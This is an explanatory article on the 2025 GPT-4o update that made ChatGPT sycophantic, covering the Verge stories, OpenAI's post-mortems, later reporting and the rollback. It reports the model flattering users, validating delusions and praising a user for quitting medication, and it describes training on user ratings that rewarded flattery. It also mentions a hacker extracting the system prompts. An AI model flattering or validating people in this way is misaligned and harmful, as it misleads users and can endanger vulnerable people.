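# The Verge's reporting on the GPT-4o sycophancy update and rollback of 2025

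## What The Verge reported in April and May 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its chatbot ChatGPT that led it to flatter users and endorse almost anything they wrote. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The Verge, an American technology news site, covered the complaints, the withdrawal and OpenAI's explanations in four short stories.

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept revising it under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in that first year. "GPT-4o" therefore covers several versions that behaved differently, which makes complaints about it harder to check. The version at issue here is the April 25 update, named for the day OpenAI finished rolling it out.

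In writing about AI, sycophancy means a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or of the user's own interests. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the online slang term "glazing" as a synonym. OpenAI had already ruled out the behavior in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, which says that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune, quoted that passage while the complaints were still coming in.

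### The timeline

OpenAI later published its own day-by-day account, and posts on X by its chief executive, Sam Altman, provide the remaining details.

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI starts rolling out the update.
- Friday, April 25: The rollout finishes. Altman announces the update as an improvement in both intelligence and personality. An X user complains that the model has felt "very yes-man like lately", and Altman replies "yeah it glazes too much" and promises a fix.
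- Sunday, April 27: Altman writes that the last couple of GPT-4o updates have made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.
- Monday, April 28: OpenAI begins the rollback, which means replacing the new version with the previous one. The job takes about 24 hours.
- Tuesday, April 29: Altman reports that the rollback is complete for free users. OpenAI publishes a first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).
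- Friday, May 2: OpenAI publishes its longer explanation, with the account of the rollout and rollback.

The Sunday-night step was a new system prompt, which takes effect quickly because it changes only the text that comes before each conversation and leaves the trained model alone. It is also a weaker remedy. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) relays a suggestion from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, that training had built the sycophancy into the model's weights, where prompting alone could not easily reverse it. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) guessed that OpenAI had removed a line in the prompt telling the model to "match the user's vibe", but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed this.

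Similar complaints had appeared before April 25. Crouse (2025) reported them in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*, published by eWeek on April 22.

### The four stories

- Gaby Del Valle, in *New ChatGPT 'glazes too much,' says Sam Altman* (April 2025), covered the users' complaints. Del Valle quotes Altman's post of April 27 and mentions no rollback, which puts the story at about April 28.
- Jay Peters, in *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update* (April 2025), covered the rollback. Peters writes that it began "Monday night" and would reach paying users "hopefully today", so the story dates from April 29. The Verge added a statement from OpenAI on April 30.
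- Peters, in *OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be 'uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress'* (April 2025), summarized OpenAI's first explanation, on April 29 or 30.
- Emma Roth, in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update* (May 2025; the misspelling is in the headline), covered the second. Roth places the withdrawal "last week" and OpenAI's post on "Friday", which points to the week of May 5.

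Three of the four stories rely almost entirely on what OpenAI and Altman had published. Only Del Valle's includes an attempt by The Verge to observe the behavior firsthand.

### Del Valle on the complaints

Del Valle opens by reporting that Altman reversed himself in less than 48 hours, first announcing a better personality and then posting that it had become annoying. The body of the story is about two screenshots that users had shared.

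In one exchange, a user told ChatGPT that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". GPT-4o answered, "That's incredibly powerful. You're stepping into something very big", then described the user as claiming identity with God. In the other, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals. It replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

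Del Valle handles the two a little differently. The medication screenshot "purported to show" its exchange, whereas the story relates the god exchange as plain fact, though a screenshot is the evidence for both. The story also states that users got "uniform praise" whatever they typed, including users who seemed to have symptoms of psychosis. That goes further than a handful of screenshots can. It also sits awkwardly with what comes next, because when a Verge editor entered the same text, GPT-4o gave "more measured" advice. ("The same text" follows directly on the medication example, so that is presumably the message the editor used.)

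The Verge then noted, in what is probably the story's most useful observation, that Altman had called the model annoying and said it glazed too much, but had not otherwise addressed the worry that such answers could hurt someone. As of about April 28, his public remarks covered only the nuisance of a chatbot that overpraises things like cover letters, not the more serious problem of one that congratulates a person in the middle of a psychotic episode for quitting medication. The Verge asked OpenAI for comment and got no response.

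### Peters on the rollback

Peters covered the story about a day later, when OpenAI was already removing the update. Peters reconstructed events from public posts and improved on Del Valle's chronology by showing that the first admission came much sooner than 48 hours after the launch. An X user made the "yes-man" complaint less than ten minutes after Altman's Friday announcement, and Altman agreed soon afterwards. The Sunday post that most outlets led with was therefore a second admission, two days after the first.

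Peters also reports that OpenAI withdrew the update in stages. According to Altman, all free users had the old version back on Tuesday, while paying users were still waiting. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces his post, dated April 29, in which he says the process began "last night". That post and OpenAI's May 2 account both support Peters's dates. OpenAI said it began the rollback on Monday and spread the work over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

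Peters's story goes from Altman's promise of fixes on Sunday to the rollback on Monday night without mentioning the new system prompt in between. Peters could hardly have included it, because although Altman's post had said that some fixes would come "today", OpenAI did not describe what it had done on Sunday night until May 2.

Both Verge stories also leave out part of Altman's Sunday post. In the full text, which Nolan printed, Altman adds in brackets that there are "some very good parts" to the new personality. The omission changes little, though it removes a hint that OpenAI still liked some of what it had shipped. Peters's version keeps the phrase "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which means that Altman was not blaming the April 25 update alone.

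### What a screenshot can establish

An authentic screenshot proves that the model gave a certain answer at least once. Even one bad answer can be serious when people consult the product about their health. But screenshots are poor evidence of whether an answer was typical.

A language model writes an answer by calculating probabilities for the next word or word fragment, picking one partly at random, and repeating. Two people who type the same sentence into the same version of a model can therefore get answers that differ in tone and sometimes in substance.

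The visible message may also be only part of what the model received. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations through its memory feature, users can write custom instructions, and the screenshot may leave out earlier messages in the same conversation. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025), a reprint of a story from Inc., gives an example. A user asked whether they were among the smartest and most impressive people alive, and ChatGPT said yes, citing "everything we've talked about", from economic history to Japanese kitchen knives. Nobody else could have reproduced that answer by copying the question. OpenAI later wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

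Shared screenshots are also a skewed sample, because people post the answers that shock or amuse them, and others pass on the most extreme of those. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If each had sent one message, and one reply in a million had been as bad as the medication reply, there would have been 500 such replies in a week. That would be enough to cause a scandal, but not to show what an ordinary user saw. A user can also stage a screenshot by telling the model beforehand to be effusive, or by editing the image.

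The last difficulty is knowing which version of "GPT-4o" a person was using between Thursday and Tuesday. It might have been the model from before the update, the update with its original system prompt, the update with the Sunday-night prompt, or the older model again after the rollback. On Tuesday, the version could depend on whether the person paid for ChatGPT.

### Why one retest settles so little

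All of this also applies to the Verge editor's test. Del Valle doesn't say when it took place. If the editor typed the message on Monday, the model was already running under instructions that OpenAI had written to suppress this kind of reply. A measured answer would then be a sign that the patch worked, but weak evidence about the model the users in the screenshots had talked to. The editor's account also had its own history and settings.

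Even if the version and settings were identical, one answer is a very small sample. If, for illustration, the update praised the medication message in three runs out of ten, a single retest would give a measured answer 70% of the time. If it praised the message in one run out of a hundred, a retest would give a measured answer 99% of the time. Someone who had thought these two rates equally likely and then saw one measured answer should move from 50–50 to about 59–41 in favor of the lower rate. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in ten, a tester would need 29 measured answers in a row, because 0.9 to the 29th power is about 0.047.

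The retest shows that not every user got the praise every time, which is a reason to discount the story's "uniform praise". It does not show that the screenshots were fake or highly unusual. Del Valle was right to print the retest, since the screenshots alone would have given readers a more lopsided picture.

For a few days, journalists could have run a better test. The Decoder noted on April 26 that OpenAI's developer API still offered an endpoint, "chatgpt-4o-latest", that pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. A journalist could have sent it the same message fifty times, without memory or custom instructions affecting the results, and counted the sycophantic replies. That test can no longer be run. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, OpenAI shut down the endpoint in February 2026 and has never offered a dated copy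 of the later GPT-4o versions. The most recent dated copy is from November 2024, five months before the update.

The better evidence that the screenshots reflected something real came from OpenAI. Altman, whose company had usage data that outsiders could not see, agreed with the complaint on the first day, and OpenAI then pulled the model, which a company does not usually do over a few doctored images. This confirms the general tendency but not any particular exchange. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reports that OpenAI declined to comment when the BBC asked about a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to come off medication.

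### How typical were The Verge's examples?

The two exchanges in Del Valle's story were among the most extreme that users posted. Most of the examples in The Star are milder and sillier. ChatGPT told one Reddit user that a draft of a school paper was among the "most honest, most powerful reflections" it had ever seen anyone write about a project. Another user deliberately misspelled a question about their IQ and got an estimate of 130 to 145. The writer Tim Urban, whom Nolan quotes, pasted in chapters of a manuscript and said he felt like Mark Twain. Altman's word "annoying" fits this flattery about ordinary work fairly well.

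Other users were clearly testing how far ChatGPT would go. Willison cited a Reddit post that pitched a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and, by the poster's account, recommended investing $30,000 in it. This case is better evidence than most because the poster shared the prompt, so other people could try it while the update was live. The god and medication screenshots may also have been tests, since neither shows whether the user was ill or testing the chatbot. The replies are bad either way, but they reached a vulnerable person only if the user was ill.

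News outlets repeated some of the same examples, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of incidents. Nolan and Del Valle both used the god screenshot. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) took its medication case from the BBC. It took another case from Mashable, in which ChatGPT reassured someone who claimed to have saved a toaster at the expense of three cows and two cats. The medication reply that the BBC quoted ("I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey") differs from the one in The Verge, so the quotes may come from similar answers to two users or from different parts of one long answer.

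Inc.'s reporter also ran a retest, using the question about being one of the smartest and most impressive people alive. ChatGPT called the reporter "one of the most interesting people I know" and went no further, which was milder than the response in the screenshot. The reporter suggested that OpenAI might already have changed the model.

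## OpenAI's own account of what went wrong

Most of what outsiders know about why GPT-4o flattered people comes from OpenAI's longer explanation, posted on May 2. Only OpenAI had the training records, and screenshots could show the flattery but not its cause.

### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses from people or existing models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

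The scores come from several sources, which OpenAI calls reward signals. OpenAI wants them to capture, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Some signals count for more than others, and the mix shapes the resulting model.

The April 25 update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others", each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable answers, and so "likely" amplified the shift.

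OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published it three days after finishing the rollback. It gave the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one example of a change that "may have played a part". It didn't say what the primary signal measures, or how memory or fresher data could weaken that signal.

OpenAI blamed memory only in some cases. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the machine-learning researcher Lambert (2025) takes this to mean that accumulated settings and history made the flattery worse for some users but made no difference for most. Lambert adds that such effects are very hard to test before release because OpenAI would have to invent test users who cover the whole range of normal use.

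### A worked example

The example below shows how an extra signal can do this without anyone deciding to reward flattery. It uses invented numbers, because OpenAI published no weights, and assumes that the total is a plain weighted average.

Suppose the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The user signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user signal has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

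- Honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- Flattering answer: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer wins once 0.7w is greater than 0.3, which means once w exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Weight on the user signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | Honesty |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Flattery |

The primary signal scores the honest answer higher by the same margin in both rows, but it has less weight in the second. The example also suggests how changes that look harmless individually can do damage together. If two changes each moved a quarter of the total weight onto signals that favor agreeable answers, the honest answer would still score higher after either change alone, but both together would put w at 0.5 and the flattering answer would score higher.

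Lambert also thinks OpenAI probably trained a second model to predict which thumb a user would click, and used its predictions as the reward. Such a predictor is imperfect, and reinforcement learning tends to find the kinds of answer the predictor overrates. Lambert's claim that training with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one seems too strong, because the weights matter as well as how easy each signal is to exploit. At w = 0.3 in the example, even a flattering answer with a perfect user score of 1 would total 0.65, below the honest answer's 0.71.

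One weakness of thumbs data is that people rate an answer soon after reading it. Someone who gets bad advice about a business plan may not find out for months. OpenAI defended the signal by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is plausible, but OpenAI made no similar claim for the thumbs-up, and Lambert wonders who regularly clicks that button.

### Why the release checks let it through

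OpenAI described four kinds of check. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts, covering areas such as math, coding, chat and personality. In spot checks, which the company internally calls "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the model. Safety evaluations focus mainly on harm that a malicious user could do, but also cover high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. An A/B test gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one.

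The offline evaluations "generally looked good", and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called sycophancy one of the most likely failures and said it was not that hard to test for.

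OpenAI came close to admitting a flaw in its A/B test when it wrote that the test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy. The same post lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the things its A/B tests measure, so OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good ratings and then judged it partly by its ratings. If flattery earns a thumbs-up in training, it will probably earn one in the test too, so a good result is weak evidence that the answers were good for people.

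It is less clear why the safety evaluations did not reveal a problem, since they cover health and one of the worst screenshots concerned medication. OpenAI did not report how the update scored on them. The test prompts may have asked for information or advice, whereas the user in the screenshot announced a decision already made.

The only warning came from the spot checks. Some testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but by OpenAI's account nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' concerns against good numbers. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users who had tried the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

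Commentators differ on how bad a decision it was. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI ignored experts who "raised the alarm", a stronger claim than any in OpenAI's account. Lambert is more forgiving. He estimates that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of measurements to review before release, and points out that researchers are trained to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. That is a reasonable defense of how OpenAI treated the testers' vague remarks, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a sycophancy test, since sycophancy was against OpenAI's own Model Spec and the company acknowledged that it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

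The difficulty of measuring personality wasn't new either. In an August 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI announced a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, but admitted that it could not say exactly how the new answers differed. It wrote that measuring such changes was still a research problem.

### The system prompt fix

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted the system prompts from before and after OpenAI's Sunday-night change. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) and Willison (2025) both printed the main differences. OpenAI had replaced instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

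OpenAI confirmed that the "vibe" line in the system prompt did not cause the sycophancy, according to a correction Willison later added. Other observers said the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The prompt had looked like the cause for about a day. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had written that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found "an antidote". In the May 2 post, OpenAI describes the new prompt only as a quick way to reduce the harm before the rollback.

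Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that instructing a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious".

### What OpenAI promised

The May 2 post contains these commitments:

- Add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- Treat behavior problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
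- Add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in some cases, so that interested users can try a model and comment before launch.
- Give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
- Improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The last item followed OpenAI's admission that it had not "proactively" announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The admission is only loosely true, since Altman had advertised the new personality on X and the release notes had an entry for April 25. The entry mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and math, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive, but it did not mention user ratings.

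Nearly all of these promises concern catching a bad model before release, with little about how to avoid training one. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI never said in the post that it would stop using thumbs data as a reward signal. Three months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback", but gave no details.

### How the two posts fit together

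The April 29 post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, gave much less detail. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The post did not define short-term feedback, describe OpenAI's release checks or mention the testers' doubts. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and thought the most notable thing about it was that OpenAI had published it at all.

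OpenAI's description of the harm also changed. On April 29, it called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said such interactions could cause distress. By May 2, it was saying that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it named mental health and emotional over-reliance as safety concerns. It also acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. This addressed the worry Del Valle had raised about Altman's first remarks.

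OpenAI's two posts appear to conflict on its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the first, OpenAI presents the ratings as a routine input, saying it teaches its models to apply the Model Spec by "incorporating user signals" such as these. In the second, it says this update introduced an additional reward signal based on them. Willison (2025) was surprised by the second post because OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years and now seemed to be using them this way for the first time.

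The two statements can both be true. A company can use ratings in training without turning them directly into a reward, for example by using them to choose which conversations the model should learn from. The August 2024 release note already mentions experiments with research methods "based on user feedback". According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who clicks either thumb gives OpenAI the whole conversation to train on, even if that user has otherwise opted out. OpenAI had probably long used thumbs data indirectly, then began in April 2025 to reward the model for predicted or actual approval, but it has not said so explicitly. The first post could also have been a loose description of a practice that was only days old.

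### What Peters kept and dropped

Jay Peters's second story for The Verge consists almost entirely of accurate quotations from OpenAI's April 29 post. It includes the post's two most important statements, on thumbs data and short-term feedback. A reader would have concluded that ratings were a normal part of training and that OpenAI had relied on them too heavily, which is a fair summary of what OpenAI had said by then.

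Two of the omissions matter. Peters left out OpenAI's promise to change how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", the only proposed fix that directly addressed the cause OpenAI had named. Peters also shortened a promise to let more users test models and give feedback "before deployment", writing only that OpenAI would be "expanding ways" for users to give feedback. Without "before deployment", a plan for earlier testing sounds like a plan to collect more of the ratings that had caused the problem.

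The headline also slightly misapplies the phrase "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress" to the update. OpenAI had used it to describe sycophantic interactions in general, though the difference is minor because OpenAI had just called the update sycophantic.

### What Roth kept and dropped

Emma Roth had better material and chose well from it. The headline, that OpenAI "screwed up testing", is a blunt but fair summary of what the company had conceded. Roth reports the good test results, the testers' doubts and the decision to launch anyway, then quotes OpenAI on what its evaluations missed. OpenAI's post has nothing comparable to the Rolling Stone report Roth cites on people whose delusions ChatGPT seemed to feed. Roth notes that some of those cases came before the update.

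The Verge's account of the cause is less precise than OpenAI's. Roth writes that using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may have weakened the primary reward signal, whereas OpenAI blamed the combined effect of all the changes. Roth also reports that memory "can amplify sycophancy", but leaves out OpenAI's statement that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The story omits the Sunday-night prompt change and OpenAI's explicit admission that no release test tracked sycophancy. It also drops "in some cases" from the promise of an alpha phase. Roth quotes "key issues" where the post has "key problems", the wording Willison copied on the day the post appeared, though the meaning is the same.

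Roth's use of the plural "updates" is more misleading. After recalling Altman's complaint about the latest GPT-4o updates, Roth writes that "in these updates" OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. OpenAI had said this about only one update. The plural seems to come from Altman, who had blamed "the last couple of" updates, and Peters had already written of "recent updates" in the first rollback story. But Altman was talking about how the model behaved, and Roth turned his remark into a statement about how OpenAI had trained it.

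If OpenAI had used the thumbs signal in its previous GPT-4o update, which its release notes date to March 27, the signal might account for the flattery that eWeek reported on April 22. But OpenAI says the signal arrived with the April 25 update, which nobody outside the company had used before April 24 except the few people in the A/B test. If so, something else must have caused the earlier model's flattery, and OpenAI did not say what.

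Even so, Roth preserved more of OpenAI's caution than some later writers did. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, quotes OpenAI's statement that the changes weakened the primary signal but omits the words "we believe". It also says that OpenAI gave more weight to user satisfaction, though the company never disclosed any weights.

### How far to trust a company's post-mortem

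OpenAI's admissions about the launch are quite credible. The company knew firsthand whether it had a sycophancy test and whether its testers had voiced doubts, and it had no obvious reason to invent facts that made it look careless. Mowshowitz, who otherwise criticizes the post harshly, accepts that it gives good information on the launch decision.

OpenAI's explanation of the training failure is weaker evidence. The company published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, which would be the natural test. If that version flattered people just as much, the thumbs data could not have been the main cause.

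OpenAI's 2025 post has no figures like those the company published about a later problem. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why OpenAI's newer models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI also compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words, and the reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the versions with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. Outsiders could not verify these figures, but they could see why OpenAI blamed that signal.

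A company giving its own account also chooses which questions to answer. The Georgetown brief, dated July 30, 2025, lists several that OpenAI had left open, including who approved the update, what score it needed to pass and how OpenAI had checked that its fixes worked. By then, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of those fixes and had not arranged for independent verification of them.

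## What insiders, later Verge stories and lawsuits added

In November 2025, The New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The article largely supports OpenAI's account of the launch and explains why the update did so well in testing. However, its sources contradict OpenAI on how clearly the company's staff had named the problem.

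### Inside the launch decision

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. The company ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but had not said that those patterns favored this update. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, which was "controversial at the time". By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI.

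A higher return rate is ambiguous, because people go back to both useful tools and flatterers. OpenAI had some reason to be careful with this measure. In the fall of 2024, its researchers and a team at MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have been the cause, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. But after that study, a rise in daily use was poor evidence that an update was good for people.

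OpenAI launched HH despite an objection from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which had run the spot check. A member said the team found HH "off", too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The team may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without using the word in its formal feedback. The Times reports that the Slack channel predated the launch decision but doesn't give the channel's date. If the employees are right, Mowshowitz's charge in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that OpenAI ignored experts who "raised the alarm" is fairer than it looked in May.

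Many of the sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, which makes their accounts harder to assess here. People whose team lost an argument may remember their warning as clearer than it was, while OpenAI had an incentive to play it down. Three sources are better than one, but colleagues can pick up the same version of events from each other. The Slack messages would settle how clear the warning was, but they are not public. Readers can be more confident of the points that OpenAI has also admitted.

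The Times adds less about the cause. It reports that the ChatGPT teams met in a "war room" on Monday, April 28, and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This is simpler than OpenAI's explanation, which was that several changes had acted together, and the Times gives no new measurements. It also reports that OpenAI was already working on the sycophancy test it lacked, and that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

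### Which version OpenAI restored

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI decided on Sunday, April 27, to go back to GG, a version it had released in late March. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names a version from November 2024, without giving a source.

The other evidence fits a return to GG much better. OpenAI wrote on May 2 that it had returned to "the previous GPT-4o version". In its release notes, OpenAI describes reverting "the most recent update", and the GPT-4o update before the April 25 one is dated March 27. Returning to the November version would also have undone the January 2025 update, which moved the model's knowledge cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. The Times reports that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding by going back further.

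The November date may come from OpenAI's developer service, where the newest dated copy of GPT-4o is from that month. In March, OpenAI promised developers a dated copy of GG "in the coming weeks" but never offered one.

The choice matters because GG was sycophantic too.

### Signs that the problem was older than the update

The Verge had already published three hints of this. In one, Peters quoted a user who called the model "very yes-man like lately" within ten minutes of Altman's announcement. That is weak evidence by itself, because the rollout had begun only the day before and "lately" could have meant since then.

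Altman's remark that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic is much stronger evidence. He had access to OpenAI's data, and the last two updates came on March 27 and April 25. If he meant that literally, he was criticizing the March version, which OpenAI was about to restore. eWeek's report on the rollback also traced the problem to the March update.

The third hint was the Rolling Stone report Roth cited, about people who believed they had "awakened" ChatGPT. Some of those cases predated the update, so the rollback could not remove their cause. Mowshowitz made the same point in May, writing that the update had made things "way worse but the pattern isn't new".

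Together, these hints implied that the rollback would make ChatGPT less sycophantic without ending the problem. Roth's readers had most of the relevant facts, but the story doesn't say which version OpenAI had restored, and that fact connected the others.

The Times investigation suggests the problem may predate GG. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had. OpenAI didn't release GG until March 27, so many of the emails were probably about an earlier version.

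Training on users' choices between answers may also explain flattery that predates the reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices. If people tend to pick the more flattering answer, this training could have made the model more flattering. The account is secondhand, though, and does not date the comparisons.

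### After the rollback

The Times reports that ChatGPT kept acting as an echo chamber for some people through the spring and summer of 2025. It told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died.

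Those cases cannot show how common such crises were, how many would have happened without the chatbot, or how one version of GPT-4o compared with another. But the April 25 update was in use for less than a week, so it is a poor explanation for conversations that went on for months.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published on August 7 with the model that replaced GPT-4o, provides the best measurement of the sycophancy that remained after the rollback. OpenAI gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled those from real users and might prompt flattery, then scored the answers, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040.

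OpenAI's release notes list no new version of GPT-4o after the rollback, so the 0.145 score probably belongs to GG. If so, the restored model still scored almost three times as high for sycophancy as its fast replacement. OpenAI published no score for the April 25 update, so it is unclear how much the rollback helped.

In early A/B tests on real conversations, OpenAI also found that sycophantic answers were 69% less common with the fast GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These are relative changes, and OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

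OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the same kind of grader scored the tests, some of the improvement may reflect answers that suit the grader. Outside judgments of GPT-5 were favorable but mixed. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that "the sycophancy still isn't great". The director of a Stanford lab that compared the two models told the Times that GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

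### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and announced its return a day later. In *ChatGPT is bringing back 4o as an option because people missed it*, Roth (2025) collected reactions from Reddit. One person wrote that losing GPT-4o "feels like someone died", and another called it "my partner, my safe place, my soul". A user who wrote of losing "my only friend" meant GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had also removed. Some complaints were practical. One subscriber canceled because eight models they used for different kinds of work had disappeared overnight.

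The following week, Turley told The Verge that he was surprised by the "level of attachment" to GPT-4o and that removing it so abruptly had been "a miss" (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). He said OpenAI had wanted to simplify the choice of models, not save money. He also promised to give users notice before retiring models in future, and said OpenAI was working to bring GPT-4o's "warmth" to GPT-5.

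Neither August story mentions the April update, although Roth had covered it three months earlier. The connection was worth making because part of what people missed about GPT-4o may have been its eager approval, which OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give less often. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since users also said they had chosen GPT-4o for creative work.

Turley told Heath that usage had risen since GPT-5's release. By October, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, he was telling staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI was again under pressure to make people return more often, one of the measures on which HH had done well.

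OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, along with several other older models. It had announced the removal 15 days earlier, on January 29 (OpenAI, 2026), so Turley kept his promise to give notice. But The Decoder reports that Altman had promised the previous October to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults, and the removal broke that promise.

OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate demand, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and only paying customers had regained access to it. If, say, one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The Decoder adds that 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

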